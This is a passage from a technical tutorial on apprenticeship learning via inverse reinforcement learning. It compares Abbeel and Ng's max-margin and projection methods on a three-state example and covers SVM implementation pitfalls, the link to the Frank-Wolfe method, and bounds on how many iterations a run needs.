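For a fixed μ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the inner maximum is ‖μE − μ‖₂, which the unit vector pointing from μ to μE attains. What remains is

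t = min over μ in H of ‖μE − μ‖₂,

the distance from the expert to the hull. If m is the nearest point of the hull and t is positive, the best weights are w = (μE − m)/t.

Geometrically, the flat boundary through m, perpendicular to the line from m to μE, separates the hull from the expert. If any point of the hull lay on the expert's side, moving a little way from m towards it would give a point of the hull closer to the expert than m. Every listed policy therefore trails the expert by at least t in the direction of w.

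The last minimization is itself a quadratic program, called the dual of the first. Its unknowns are mixture weights λⱼ, one for each listed policy:

minimize ‖μE − Σ λⱼμⱼ‖₂² subject to λⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ λⱼ = 1.

Solving it gives the nearest mixture, from which w and t follow by subtraction. Abbeel and Ng use this second program only at the end of a run, to choose the final mixture, but it could replace the first program throughout. (Approaching the nearest point of a convex set through a series of linear problems is also the pattern of the Frank-Wolfe method, a general optimization method.)

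Before we exchange the maximum and the minimum, t ≤ ε means that for every weight vector of length at most 1, some listed policy comes within ε of the expert, though the policy may differ between vectors. After the exchange, it means that a single mixture of the listed policies comes within ε of the expert for every such vector. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the loop as a zero-sum game in which one player looks for weights that distinguish the expert and the other looks for a policy that is indistinguishable from the expert under those weights. He uses the same exchange to argue that it makes no essential difference which player moves first.

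Christiano also warns that a player who responds only to the opponent's latest move may cycle. This happens in the triangle if step 2 compares the expert with the newest policy alone. If that policy is "go to A", the weights point in the direction (−1, 1), and the best response is to go to B. The weights then point in the direction (1, −1), and the best response is to go to A again. The max-margin method avoids this cycle because its weights must favour the expert over every policy on the list.

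### A complete run from policy C

The triangle is small enough to solve each program by hand. The run starts with "go to C".

| Iteration | Policies on the list | Nearest point of the hull | t | w | Expert's value under w | Best response and its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | (0, 0) | 0.721 | (0.832, 0.555) | 0.721 | A, 0.832 |
| 2 | C, A | (0.6, 0) | 0.400 | (0, 1) | 0.4 | B, 1 |
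| 3 | C, A, B | (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | – | – | – |

In the first iteration the hull is the single point (0, 0), so w points from there to the expert. Under these weights, going to A is worth 0.832 and going to B is worth 0.555, so the solver returns A.

The hull then becomes the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The point on it nearest to (0.6, 0.4) is (0.6, 0), the mixture that goes to A 60% of the time and to C 40%. This mixture matches the expert on the A-feature, so the new weights are zero on that feature and positive on the B-feature, which makes going to B the best response.

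With all three corners on the list, the hull is the whole triangle and contains the expert's point. The distance is therefore 0, so the run ends after two reinforcement-learning solves. The dual program returns mixture weights of 0.6 on A, 0.4 on B and 0 on C, so the final mixture excludes C, the initial policy.

Each best response in this run is new, and with an exact solver this holds in general. If μE lies in the feature polytope, some mixture of policies achieves the expert's value under w, so the best policy does at least as well. Every listed policy scores at least t less than the expert under the same w, so the best response cannot already be on the list while t is positive.

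### Using a support vector machine

Abbeel and Ng point out that support vector machine (SVM) software can also carry out step 2. An SVM is a classifier that separates two groups of labelled points with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from both. Here one group contains only the expert's feature expectations, labelled +1, and the other contains the feature expectations of the listed policies, all labelled −1.

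A hard-margin SVM, which must put every point on the correct side, minimizes ‖v‖₂² subject to

v·μE + b ≥ 1, and v·μⱼ + b ≤ −1 for every policy j on the list,

where v is a vector and b is an offset that lets the boundary sit anywhere in the space. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives v·(μE − μⱼ) ≥ 2. This is the quadratic program for u with 2 in place of 1, so v = 2u. To recover what the algorithm needs, the user sets

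w = v/‖v‖₂ and t = 2/‖v‖₂.

In the first iteration of the run from C, the solver returns v = (2.308, 1.538). Its length is 2.774, which gives t = 0.721. In the second iteration, the solver returns v = (0, 5), which gives t = 0.4.

Finding the maximum margin in an SVM is equivalent to finding the closest points of the two groups' convex hulls, a standard result that *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* derives rigorously. *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers* adds that the boundary cuts the shortest line between the hulls in half. In apprenticeship learning, one hull is the expert's point, so the shortest line runs from m to μE.

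Forgetting to rescale v doesn't affect step 4, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, but it does affect the stopping test. Some texts also define the margin differently. Lecture notes from the University of Washington, for example, use the smallest distance from a point to the boundary, which is half of t. With that definition and a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would stop when t reaches 0.1.

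The offset b is also necessary. Without it, the boundary has to pass through the origin. In the triangle, the policy "go to C" is at the origin, so v·μ is 0 for every v and can't be brought down to −1. *Semi-Supervised Apprenticeship Learning* (Valko, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric, 2012) used the SVM package SVMlight to run the 2004 method, but the objective printed for the paper's own extension has no offset.

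### When the classifier fails

In the max-margin method, the learner has succeeded when no flat boundary can separate μE from the points μⱼ. A hard-margin SVM works only on data that a flat boundary can separate, because it allows no misclassified points (Adams, Farnell and Story, 2020). If μE lies in the hull, it is a weighted average of the points μⱼ, so v·μE + b is the same weighted average of the numbers v·μⱼ + b. The constraints require each of those numbers to be at most −1, so their average cannot reach the 1 required for μE, and the SVM problem has no solution. This happens in the third iteration of the run from C. The program that calls the solver has to interpret "no solution" as t = 0 and stop. The original problem in w and t avoids this difficulty, since w = 0 and t = 0 always satisfy its constraints.

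Many SVM packages use a soft margin, which penalizes margin violations instead of forbidding them. A soft-margin solver returns a vector even when separation is impossible, so it no longer signals that case. It can also give a wrong distance earlier in the run, because it caps the multiplier that measures each point's influence on the boundary. The hard-margin solution requires a multiplier of 2/t² for the expert's point, which is 3.8 in the first iteration, 12.5 in the second and 200 at a distance of 0.1. With a cap of 1, the solver would return v = (0.6, 0.4) in the first iteration. This vector has the right direction, but 2/‖v‖₂ is 2.77 instead of 0.721.

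In their extension, Valko and colleagues rescale the solver's vector to length 1 and then compute the smallest lead over the listed policies. This corrects the error in scale, but if the direction is also wrong, the result is too small, because t is the largest value any direction can give. The run may then stop too early. The distance from the expert to an actual mixture can be too large but never too small, so solving the nearest-point program is the safer way to decide when to stop.

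Valko and colleagues also solved that program, using the general optimization package CVX, to obtain the mixture weights at the end. This second calculation is unnecessary if the hard-margin solver returns its multipliers, because dividing each listed policy's multiplier by the expert's gives the mixture weights.

Even an SVM solver that handles the problem correctly may stop slightly short of the optimum. Ambainis and Lim worked out how far this can turn the weights. Suppose the solver returns a vector w̄, of length at most 1, whose smallest lead is at least t − δ. The lead over the nearest mixture is then also at least t − δ. Since that lead equals t times w̄·w, it follows that w̄·w ≥ 1 − δ/t, and therefore

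‖w̄ − w‖₂ ≤ √(2δ/t).

The bound grows as the run gets closer to the expert. For δ = 0.01, it is 0.17 at a distance of 0.721 and 0.45 at a distance of 0.1. Ambainis and Lim make δ of order (1 − γ)²ε³, about 0.00001 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, to keep the effect on values small until the end. They require the same accuracy from the measured feature expectations. The time needed grows as one over the square of that accuracy, which is why the sixth power of ε appears in their running time.

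### Whether the weights are the expert's reward

Abbeel and Ng describe step 2 as an attempt to guess the reward that the expert is optimizing. This description fits the run from C only loosely. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), but the algorithm first proposes (0.832, 0.555) and then (0, 1). Neither reward explains the expert's behavior well, because another policy clearly beats the expert under each. The expert earns 0.721 under the first, where "go to A" earns 0.832, and 0.4 under the second, where "go to B" earns 1.

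The mismatch is worse if the run begins with "go to A". The first weights are then (−0.707, 0.707), and the best response is to go to B. The expert's point lies on the line between A and B, so the run ends. The only reward the algorithm has computed penalizes the A-feature, although the expert values it, because "go to A" collects more of this feature than the expert does. The weights describe how the expert differs from the policies found so far, and those differences change each time a policy is added.

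For this reason, Christiano prefers to call w a classifier. In his Arbital post, step 2 produces a rule for distinguishing the expert from every earlier policy, and step 4 looks for a policy that the rule would label as the expert. He considers "reward function" a reasonable name too, because the classifier is meant to converge towards a reward for successful human-like behaviour. The triangle gives little support for this, since its weights do not settle before the run ends and the guarantee does not require them to.

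Christiano adds that such a learner will copy every quirk of the expert that a linear function of the features can measure. If the expert wasted 10% of its episodes going to C and split the rest between A and B as before, the only matching mixture would also waste 10% of its episodes on C.

He gives an example of what can go wrong when the learner cannot match the expert. In a video game, a human player sometimes collects a star, which the learning agent cannot do. The classifier may then use stars to identify the human, and an agent trained to pursue stars may score very few points, even though it could have scored as well as the human.

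Returning a mixture reduces this problem but may not remove it. In an invented example with two features, score and stars, the human's totals are (1, 0.5). One of the agent's policies plays for score and gets (1, 0), and another chases stars with little success and gets (0, 0.3). The mixture nearest to the human's totals uses the star-chasing policy in about 14% of episodes, which lowers the average score from 1 to 0.86. Using that policy alone would lower it to 0. If no policy could collect any stars, the mixture would match the human's score exactly. Abbeel and Ng exclude both cases by assuming that the solver is optimal and that the expert acts in the same decision process as the learner.

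As a remedy, Christiano proposes that the human inspect the classifier, then demonstrate again without collecting stars. With a linear classifier, the human may be able to see the problem in the weights. Using w this way is sound even when w is far from the true reward, because a large positive weight marks something the expert does more of than the best mixture so far.

The completed list also constrains the reward. Once t is 0, the weight vectors that satisfy w·μE ≥ w·μⱼ for every policy on the list give the rewards under which no listed policy beats the expert. In the triangle, the inequalities for A and B together force the two weights to be equal, and the one for C rules out negative values, so the completed list gives everything that can be inferred about w* from the expert's position. The max-margin method does not use this set of weight vectors, since it stops as soon as t is small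 enough.

A set this narrow depends on the expert being optimal. Course slides from the University of Toronto list this assumption among the difficulties of searching for a reward. For the expert that wasted 10% of its episodes, the only solution is w = 0.

Valko and colleagues tried to bring w closer to the true weights by adding unlabelled data. They assumed that the user has many recordings, only a few of which are known to come from an expert. If good and bad recordings form separate clusters in feature space, a boundary that avoids dense regions should run between the clusters, and its direction may then be close to the true reward. In one run on a 64-by-64 gridworld, their method found mixtures that earned more true reward than the expert in the first few iterations. Performance dropped after the fifth iteration, when the growing list of generated policies began to outweigh the unlabelled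 recordings. The test favoured the method, because half of the unlabelled recordings came from the expert's policy and the other half from a policy for a different reward. Even so, the drop is informative, because better weights had briefly taken the learner beyond the expert and matching the expert more closely brought its performance back down.

Abbeel and Ng found that the weights from their driving experiments generally made intuitive sense. Later researchers have reused learned weights in new places, and the Toronto slides include examples of planning on one parking lot or terrain with weights learned on another. The guarantee for the mixed policy does not cover such reuse. For example, if state B were removed from the triangle, an agent with the weights (−0.707, 0.707) from the run that started at A would choose C, which is worth 0 to the expert, over A, which is worth 0.5.

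## Choosing reward weights by projection

The projection method does step 2 of the loop without a quadratic program. It keeps a single mixture of policies, whose feature expectations are the current point μ̄. After each reinforcement-learning solve, it blends the newest policy into this mixture in the proportion that brings μ̄ closest to the expert's feature expectations. Max-margin instead searches all mixtures of the listed policies for the one nearest to the expert.

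### The update

At the start of a run, μ̄ equals the feature expectations of the initial policy, and the weights are w = μE − μ̄. The solver returns a best response to these weights. If μₙ stands for the feature expectations of that new policy, Abbeel and Ng update the weights as follows:

λ = (μₙ − μ̄)·(μE − μ̄) / ‖μₙ − μ̄‖₂²

μ̄ ← μ̄ + λ(μₙ − μ̄)

w ← μE − μ̄

t ← ‖w‖₂

The first two lines project μE onto the line through μ̄ and μₙ, which means that they find the point of this line closest to μE. To derive the step size λ, write d = μₙ − μ̄ for the direction of the line and w for the old weights. A step of size λ leaves a squared distance to the expert of

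‖w − λd‖₂² = ‖w‖₂² − 2λ w·d + λ²‖d‖₂².

This is a parabola in λ, and its slope, −2w·d + 2λ‖d‖₂², is zero at λ = w·d/‖d‖₂². Substituting this value back gives

new t² = old t² − (w·d)²/‖d‖₂²,

so every step reduces the distance unless w·d is zero.

The new point can also be written as (1 − λ)μ̄ + λμₙ, so it belongs to a mixed policy that follows the newest policy with probability λ and the old mixture with probability 1 − λ. In their 2019 paper, Zahavy and colleagues added a line to the loop that multiplies every existing mixture probability by 1 − λ and assigns λ to the newest policy. This update removes the need for a separate program at the end.

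The weights in this method have length t, whereas max-margin weights have length 1. This difference doesn't change the best response, but the rewards passed to the solver shrink as the run approaches the expert. A solver that stops when its values change by less than a fixed amount will then stop too early, so dividing w by t before each solve is safer.

### Keeping the step between 0 and 1

The number λ can serve as a probability only if it lies between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng proved that it does whenever μE lies in the feature polytope. In that case, as with max-margin, the best response scores at least as well as the expert under w. Subtracting w·μ̄ from both sides of w·μₙ ≥ w·μE gives

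w·d ≥ w·(μE − μ̄) = ‖w‖₂².

The right-hand side is positive as long as the run has not matched the expert, so λ is positive. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives w·d ≤ ‖w‖₂‖d‖₂. Combined with the previous inequality, this gives ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖d‖₂, so w·d ≤ ‖d‖₂² and λ is at most 1.

The proof requires only that the new policy score at least as well as the expert under w, so the policy need not be an exact best response.

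An estimate of μE can lie outside the polytope, and then the formula may give a step larger than 1. Suppose errors in recording the features put the expert in the triangle example at (1.2, 0), beyond corner A. A run that starts with "go to C" has weights (1.2, 0) and finds A, and the formula gives λ = 1.2. The current point moves to (1.2, 0), so t is 0 and the run appears to have succeeded. But no mixture can reach that point, because it would have to choose A with probability 1.2 and C with probability −0.2.

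Zahavy and colleagues therefore restrict λ to the range from 0 to 1 when the expert's totals are estimates. The update finds the nearest point on the segment between μ̄ and μₙ rather than on the whole line. In the example, λ becomes 1, the current point stops at A, and t is 0.2, the true distance from the estimate to the triangle. The next best response is again A, which makes d zero and the formula for λ undefined. A program should check for this case before dividing and end the run, because no further step can help.

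The lower limit on λ matters less because w·d can be negative only when the solver is poor or the measurements are noisy. An exact solver never returns a policy that scores below the current mixture. If w·d is negative, setting λ to 0 rejects the new policy.

### The run from policy C

With the correct expert point, (0.6, 0.4), the run again begins with "go to C", so μ̄ = (0, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.4). The distance t is √0.52 = 0.721. Going to A is worth 0.6 under these weights and going to B is worth 0.4, so the solver returns A. The first update is

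d = (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0)

λ = (0.6·1 + 0.4·0)/1 = 0.6

μ̄ = (0, 0) + 0.6·(1, 0) = (0.6, 0)

w = (0.6, 0.4) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.4), with t = 0.4.

Now only B has any value, so the solver returns B. The second update is

d = (0, 1) − (0.6, 0) = (−0.6, 1)

λ = (0·(−0.6) + 0.4·1)/(0.36 + 1) = 0.4/1.36 = 0.294

μ̄ = (0.6, 0) + 0.294·(−0.6, 1) = (0.424, 0.294)

w = (0.6, 0.4) − (0.424, 0.294) = (0.176, 0.106), with t = 0.206.

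| Iteration | Last step λ | Current point μ̄ | Probability of C | w | t | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | (0, 0) | 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | 0.721 | A |
| 2 | 0.600 | (0.600, 0) | 0.400 | (0, 0.400) | 0.400 | B |
| 3 | 0.294 | (0.424, 0.294) | 0.282 | (0.176, 0.106) | 0.206 | A |
| 4 | 0.169 | (0.521, 0.245) | 0.235 | (0.079, 0.155) | 0.175 | B |
| 5 | 0.090 | (0.474, 0.313) | 0.214 | (0.126, 0.087) | 0.154 | A |

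The first two distances are the same as in the max-margin run because the hull of two policies is the segment between them. In the third iteration, max-margin reaches 0, while the projection method is still 0.206 away. Max-margin can choose any probabilities for A, B and C, including 0 for C. The projection method can only add B by scaling down its existing mixture of A and C, so the ratio of C to A stays at 2 to 3.

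By the fifth iteration, C accounts for nearly all of the remaining error. A mixture that goes to C with probability c is at least c/√2 from the side between A and B. For c = 0.214 this minimum is 0.151, and t is 0.154. The split between A and B is already about right, but each step can reduce the probability of C only by multiplying it by 1 − λ, and the steps are getting shorter.

The steps get shorter because no corner lies in the direction of the expert. From a point just short of the side, the expert is straight ahead, while A and B are far to the left and right. A step towards either corner soon begins to move away from the expert, so it has to end early. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), a survey of this family of optimization methods, describes the same difficulty for any polytope when the target is inside a face.

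The projection causes the alternation between A and B. The new weights are perpendicular to the line along which μ̄ has just moved, so the newest policy and the new mixture have the same value under them. While the expert is attainable and t is positive, the newest policy therefore can't be the best response to the new weights, but an older one can. In the third iteration, the newest policy and the mixture both have a value of 0.106, compared with 0.148 for the expert, and A returns. Under the same conditions, the max-margin method never returns to an earlier policy.

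This alternation makes progress because it compares the expert with the accumulated mixture of policies, which changes less and less. Comparing the expert with the newest policy alone leads to an endless cycle. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) describes methods of this kind as a game in which the player who sets the rewards responds to the combined record of all earlier policies.

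The starting policy matters a great deal in this example. If the run starts with "go to A", the first weights are (−0.4, 0.4), the best response is B, and λ is 0.8/2 = 0.4. The current point moves to (0.6, 0.4), and the run ends after one solve because there is no weight on C to remove. The slow zigzag also requires an expert who mixes different behaviours. If the expert always goes to A, the run from C gets A as its first best response, takes a step of 1 and ends.

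### The Frank-Wolfe method in disguise

The projection method is a special case of Frank and Wolfe's 1956 algorithm for minimizing a convex function h over a convex set. At the current point x, the algorithm calculates the gradient of h, the direction in which h rises fastest. It then finds the point y in the set whose dot product with the gradient is smallest, and moves some fraction of the way from x to y. The new point is a weighted average of two points in the set, so it is also in the set.

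Abbeel and Ng suggested the connection in their supplementary material, according to the 2021 paper, and the 2019 paper by Zahavy and colleagues proved it. The set is the feature polytope, and the function is half the squared distance to the expert:

h(x) = ½‖x − μE‖₂².

The gradient of ½‖μ − μE‖² at μ̄ is μ̄ − μE, which is −w. Minimizing the dot product of −w with a point y in the polytope of feature expectations is the same as maximizing w·y. A linear function reaches its maximum over a polytope at some corner, and each corner is the feature expectations of a deterministic policy, so this minimization is the reinforcement-learning problem with reward w·φ(s).

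| Frank-Wolfe method | Projection method |
|---|---|
| Choose a starting point x in the set | Choose an initial policy and set μ̄ to its feature expectations |
| Compute the negative gradient of h at x | Set w = μE − μ̄ |
| Find the point y that minimizes the linear approximation | Solve for the best response and measure μₙ |
| Choose the fraction that minimizes h between x and y | Compute λ |
| Move to x + λ(y − x) | Set μ̄ to μ̄ + λ(μₙ − μ̄) |

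Choosing the fraction that minimizes h is called exact line search. The factor of ½ only keeps a 2 out of the gradient. Squaring the distance leaves the nearest point the same and gives h a gradient that varies smoothly everywhere, including at the expert's point, where the unsquared distance has no gradient.

Zahavy and colleagues found the name "projection method" somewhat ironic, because optimization researchers class the Frank-Wolfe method as projection-free. Projected gradient descent, a more common alternative, takes a step against the gradient and then projects the result back onto the feasible set. Here, a gradient step of size 1 goes from any x to x − (x − μE) = μE, so projecting the result onto the polytope would mean solving the original problem. The 2004 method projects only onto a line and uses the reinforcement-learning solver to find corners.

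The projection update also appears in Gilbert's algorithm, an early method for finding the point of a polytope closest to the origin, which Gärtner and Jaggi (2009) discuss in *Coresets for Polytope Distance*. The algorithm repeatedly finds the corner with the smallest projection onto the direction of the current point, then moves to the point closest to the origin on the segment between the current point and that corner. If the axes are shifted so that the expert is at the origin, this is the projection update with λ limited to at most 1. Gärtner and Jaggi observe that Gilbert's algorithm is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method and that others have used it to train support vector machines. The quadratic program and the projection formula are thus two methods for the same geometric problem.

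Rescaling a feature can change the algorithm's iterations, despite an invariance result for the Frank-Wolfe method. *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe* (Jaggi, 2013) shows that stretching or skewing the set leaves every iteration unchanged if the function h is transformed along with it, so that each point keeps its old value of h. A user who multiplies the B-feature by 0.1 moves the points but still measures ordinary Euclidean distance between them. This changes the function being minimized, so the invariance result no longer applies.

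Line search is also optional. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the step sizes 2/(i + 1), where i is the number of the step, give the same theoretical rate, although they report that line search works better in practice. In the run from C, the fixed steps happen to do better:

| Step | λ | Policy added | Current point after the step | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | (1, 0) | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.667 | B | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.377 |
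| 3 | 0.5 | A | (0.667, 0.333) | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.4 | B | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.333 | A | (0.6, 0.4) | 0 |

The first step is always 1, so it discards C. After five steps the policies have probabilities of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 in the order the run added them, and A's three shares add up to 9/15, or 0.6. This matches the expert's proportions exactly, but only by luck, because they happen to be multiples of 1/15. The disadvantage of a fixed schedule is that a step can increase the distance, which exact line search can never do. The fourth step, for example, triples it.

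Fixed steps are useful when the learner can only estimate feature expectations from a simulator. The stochastic version in the 2019 paper uses fixed steps and increases the number of simulated episodes in proportion to (i + 1)², where i is the iteration number, so the tenth iteration needs about 30 times as many episodes as the first.

### Re-optimizing every probability

Jaggi also describes a version of the Frank-Wolfe method that does more computation at each step, which he calls fully corrective. After finding a new corner, it minimizes h over the convex hull of all the corners found so far, rather than over one segment, and so recomputes all the mixture probabilities.

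The 2021 paper by Zahavy and colleagues identifies this version as the max-margin method. The quadratic program's weights point in the same direction as the negative gradient of h at the nearest point of the hull, so the solver receives the same reward up to a positive factor. The two 2004 methods therefore differ only in how fully they use the policies already found.

Given the same list, μ̄ and new policy, the fully corrective update gets at least as close to the expert as the projection update, because the segment lies inside the hull. But max-margin won't necessarily need fewer iterations. Once the updates differ, the two methods have different weights and may find different policies, and the method that is closer now may find a less useful policy next. On their gridworld, Abbeel and Ng found projection slightly faster than max-margin, although the 2021 paper cites them for the opposite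 result.

Full correction can also drop policies. In the triangle example it gives C a probability of 0, while the projection method leaves every policy it has added with some probability, as long as its steps are smaller than 1. Jaggi cites work on a different problem, finding the smallest ball that encloses a set of points, in which full correction gave sets of points about half as large as those from the basic method.

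### Computation and memory

A projection update computes the dot products w·d and ‖d‖₂², takes one step along d, and computes the length of the new w. This requires about 4k multiplications for k features, or 256 for 64 features. The count is the same in every iteration, and the update uses only the vectors μE, μ̄ and μₙ.

The quadratic program grows because each new policy adds a constraint. With 64 features and 30 policies, it has to store 1,920 numbers for the policies' feature expectations. Calculating the dot products of a new policy's vector with the 30 already there takes as many multiplications as 7 projection updates, and solving the program requires further computation. Gärtner and Jaggi report that the time for most support-vector training algorithms usually grows with the cube of the number of points. At that rate, going from 30 policies to 300 would multiply the solving time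 by 1,000.

Even so, the difference rarely has much effect on total run time. In value iteration on a 100-by-100 grid with four actions and γ = 0.99, each sweep updates 40,000 state-action values and reduces the largest possible error by only 1%. Cutting that error by a factor of 100 takes 459 sweeps, or more than 18 million updates, for a single best response. If the quadratic program saves even one such solve, it probably saves far more computation than it adds.

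The projection update does not need the old feature expectations, but discarding them saves little memory if the learner has to keep the old policies to run the mixture. Each policy's feature expectations are a vector of 64 numbers, while a policy table for this grid has 10,000 entries and a neural network may have millions of parameters.

### When each version is the better choice

If a solve takes minutes or hours, max-margin is usually the better choice. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, likewise suggest that Frank-Wolfe methods in general may benefit from more work on the corners already found when the linear problem takes a lot of compute. Jaggi warns that the inner problem in full correction can become as hard as the original one. That is unlikely here, because the inner problem involves only a few dozen listed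 policies, while the original involves the vastly larger set of all deterministic policies.

The projection method makes more sense when each solve takes little compute and the run may last for thousands of iterations, or when no reliable quadratic-program solver is available. It takes a few lines of code and has no solver tolerance to set. It also still works when the expert's point falls inside the hull, where a hard-margin support vector machine fails, because the formula returns a smaller t.

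The projection algorithm converges most slowly when the expert's point lies on the boundary of the polytope, where Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi say the zigzag occurs. Zahavy and colleagues note that an expert's point is always on the boundary if the expert is optimal for some reward and its feature expectations are known exactly. The slowdown in the triangle example can therefore also occur in larger problems. *Fast convergence of Frank-Wolfe algorithms on polytopes* (2024) analyses variants that avoid it, including one with away steps, which directly reduce the probability of a bad policy.

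A user can also combine the two methods. The projection run from C has found all three corners after its second solve, and a single quadratic program over them would return the exact mixture of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B. The run's t is 0.206 at that point because it measures the distance to one mixture, not to the hull. Solving the program every ten iterations, for example, would detect most such cases with little extra computation.

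The proof that λ lies between 0 and 1 only requires the new policy to score at least as well as the expert under w, so a policy already on the list may qualify and save a call to the solver. In the third iteration, the expert scores 0.148 and A scores 0.176, so the learner can step towards A without a new solve. The learner does then have to keep the old feature expectations after all, but 30 dot products take little computation compared with a solve. In the run from C, every step after the second solve is towards a policy already on the list.

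## How many iterations a run needs and when to stop

In the triangle example, the max-margin run ended after two calls to the solver, while the projection run from the same start was still 0.154 from the expert in its fifth iteration. Abbeel and Ng proved an upper bound on the number of iterations either version needs to come within any positive tolerance ε of the expert. The bound depends on ε, the number of features k and the discount factor γ, but not on the number of states or actions. The main proof assumes that the solver finds a true best response and that some mixture of policies matches the expert's totals.

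### What one step gains

As before, μ̄ is the current point, w = μE − μ̄ is the vector of weights, t is its length, and d = μₙ − μ̄ points from the current point to the newest policy. A projection step leaves

new t² = t² − (w·d)²/‖d‖².

Let r be the distance from the expert to the newest policy, and let q = w·μₙ − w·μE be that policy's lead over the expert under the current weights. Since d is the sum of w and the vector from μE to μₙ,

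w·d = t² + q and ‖d‖² = t² + 2q + r².

Substituting these and simplifying gives

new t² = (t²r² − q²)/(t² + 2q + r²).

Leaving out q² can only make the right-hand side larger. Leaving out 2q also makes it larger, but only if q is not negative. This is where the proof needs the best response to score at least as well as the expert. It does whenever the expert's point lies in the feature polytope, so q is at least 0. Hence

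new t² ≤ t² · r²/(r² + t²).

The fraction increases with r, so an upper limit on r gives a bound for every step. Each feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so two points of the polytope differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) in each of k entries. Their distance is therefore at most D = √k/(1 − γ), and

new t² ≤ t² · D²/(D² + t²).

The same bound holds for max-margin, whose update gets at least as close to the expert as a projection from the same point would.

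In the triangle, D² is 8. The first step from C starts at t² = 0.52, and the bound on the squared distance after that step is 0.488. The actual value is 0.16, because A's distance from the expert is much less than D and A also scores higher than the expert under the first weights.

### From one step to a whole run

Abbeel and Ng multiplied the factors together. While t is above ε, each step multiplies t by at most D/√(D² + ε²). The run starts at a distance of at most D, so it reaches ε after at most

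N = 2 ln(D/ε)/ln(1 + ε²/D²) ≈ 2(D²/ε²) ln(D/ε)

steps. With D = √k/(1 − γ), this is of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²) times log(k/((1 − γ)ε)), the bound in their theorem.

This calculation uses the factor for t = ε at every step, although the bound promises faster progress when t is larger. Taking reciprocals of the one-step bound avoids the waste:

1/(new t²) ≥ (D² + t²)/(D²t²) = 1/t² + 1/D².

Each step therefore adds at least 1/D² to 1/t². After N steps, 1/t² is at least N/D², so D²/ε² steps are enough, without a logarithm in the bound. Zahavy and colleagues had earlier removed the logarithm by treating the projection method as a special case of the Frank-Wolfe method and applying a standard theorem for that method. This gives t² ≤ 4D²/(N + 1), which has the same order but a constant four times larger.

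For 64 features and a tolerance ε of 0.01 on the normalized scale, where every total lies between 0 and 1, D is 8 and D/ε is 800. The 2004 expression then gives about 8.6 million iterations, the reciprocal argument gives 640,000, and the general Frank-Wolfe theorem gives about 2.6 million.

The 2004 paper has an inconsistency that can confuse a reader who checks the proof. The lemma for a single step limits the length of a vector of feature totals to k/(1 − γ), but the proof of the theorem uses √k/(1 − γ). The lemma's limit is true but unnecessarily loose. Using it throughout would put k² in place of k in the main factor of the bound, which would make that factor 64 times larger here. Ambainis and Lim use √k in their version of the lemma. (Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method of 2008 depends on k only through its logarithm.)

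### Why real runs are shorter

Even 640,000 solves would make the algorithm useless on most problems, yet Abbeel and Ng ran their own experiments for only 30 iterations. In the triangle, one can compare the bounds with an actual projection run from C:

| Tolerance | 2004 expression | D²/ε² | r²/ε², with r the distance to the farthest corner | Steps in the projection run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,350 | 800 | 72 | 11 |
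| 0.01 | 903,000 | 80,000 | 7,200 | about 1,150 |

Much of the excess comes from D, because the proof treats the polytope as if it could fill the cube of conceivable feature totals. In the 2004 gridworld, each of the 64 features marks one region, so exactly one feature equals 1 in any state and the normalized totals add up to 1. Two such vectors are at most √2 apart, which reduces the bound from 640,000 steps to 20,000. If every policy the solver returned were within 0.1 of the expert, the same argument would give a bound of 100 steps.

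The proof also assumes that each best response only ties with the expert. If a best response beats the expert by q, the step is longer and the remaining distance is shorter. For max-margin, the proof includes only the gain along one segment, not any gain from recalculating the other probabilities.

Some problems do require many policies. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi cite a lower bound on the error of any method that adds one corner per step. The bound shrinks only as 1/N while the number of steps, N, does not exceed the number of dimensions. For example, the triangle's start state could lead to 64 absorbing destinations, each with its own feature, and the expert could visit them equally often. The best mixture of n policies that each go to a different destination is then √(1/n − 1/64) from the expert. With 30 policies the distance is 0.133, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires all 64. Max-margin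 also needs all 64, because no choice of probabilities can make up for destinations that none of its policies visit.

### Why the projection method zigzags

If θ is the angle between w and d, the projection formula becomes new t = t sin θ. A step therefore removes most of the distance when d points almost straight at the expert, and very little when d is nearly at right angles to w.

In the triangle run from C, where the steps alternate between A and B, the angle is 34° in the first iteration, 65° in the fifth and 73° in the eleventh. It keeps approaching 90°. Over many steps, 1/t² grows by about 8.7 per step, so halving the distance t takes four times as many steps in total.

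This is slow because, when the solution lies on a face of the polytope and some additional regularity conditions hold, the error of the Frank-Wolfe method with line search cannot shrink much faster than 1/N. Canon and Cullum (1968) and Wolfe (1970) showed this, as summarized by Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi. Here the error is half the squared distance, so the term D²/ε² can have the right dependence on ε even when its constant is far too large.

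An expert inside the polytope is easier to match. Suppose the polytope contains a ball of radius δ around μE. The point of the ball farthest in the direction of w leads the expert by δt, so the best response leads by at least as much. Putting q ≥ δt into the formula for one step gives

new t² ≤ t²(1 − δ²/r²).

The squared distance then shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, which optimization researchers call a linear rate. The percentage can be very small. For an expert in the triangle that wastes 10% of its episodes on C, δ is 0.071 and r can be as large as 0.837, so the guaranteed reduction is only 0.7% per step.

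An expert that is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary, where δ is 0. Zahavy and colleagues consider moving such a target slightly inward by mixing its totals with those of a random policy. This might work if the totals were exact, but when they are estimated, the user does not know how far the target lies from the polytope or in which direction, so a small shift may leave it outside.

### Away steps

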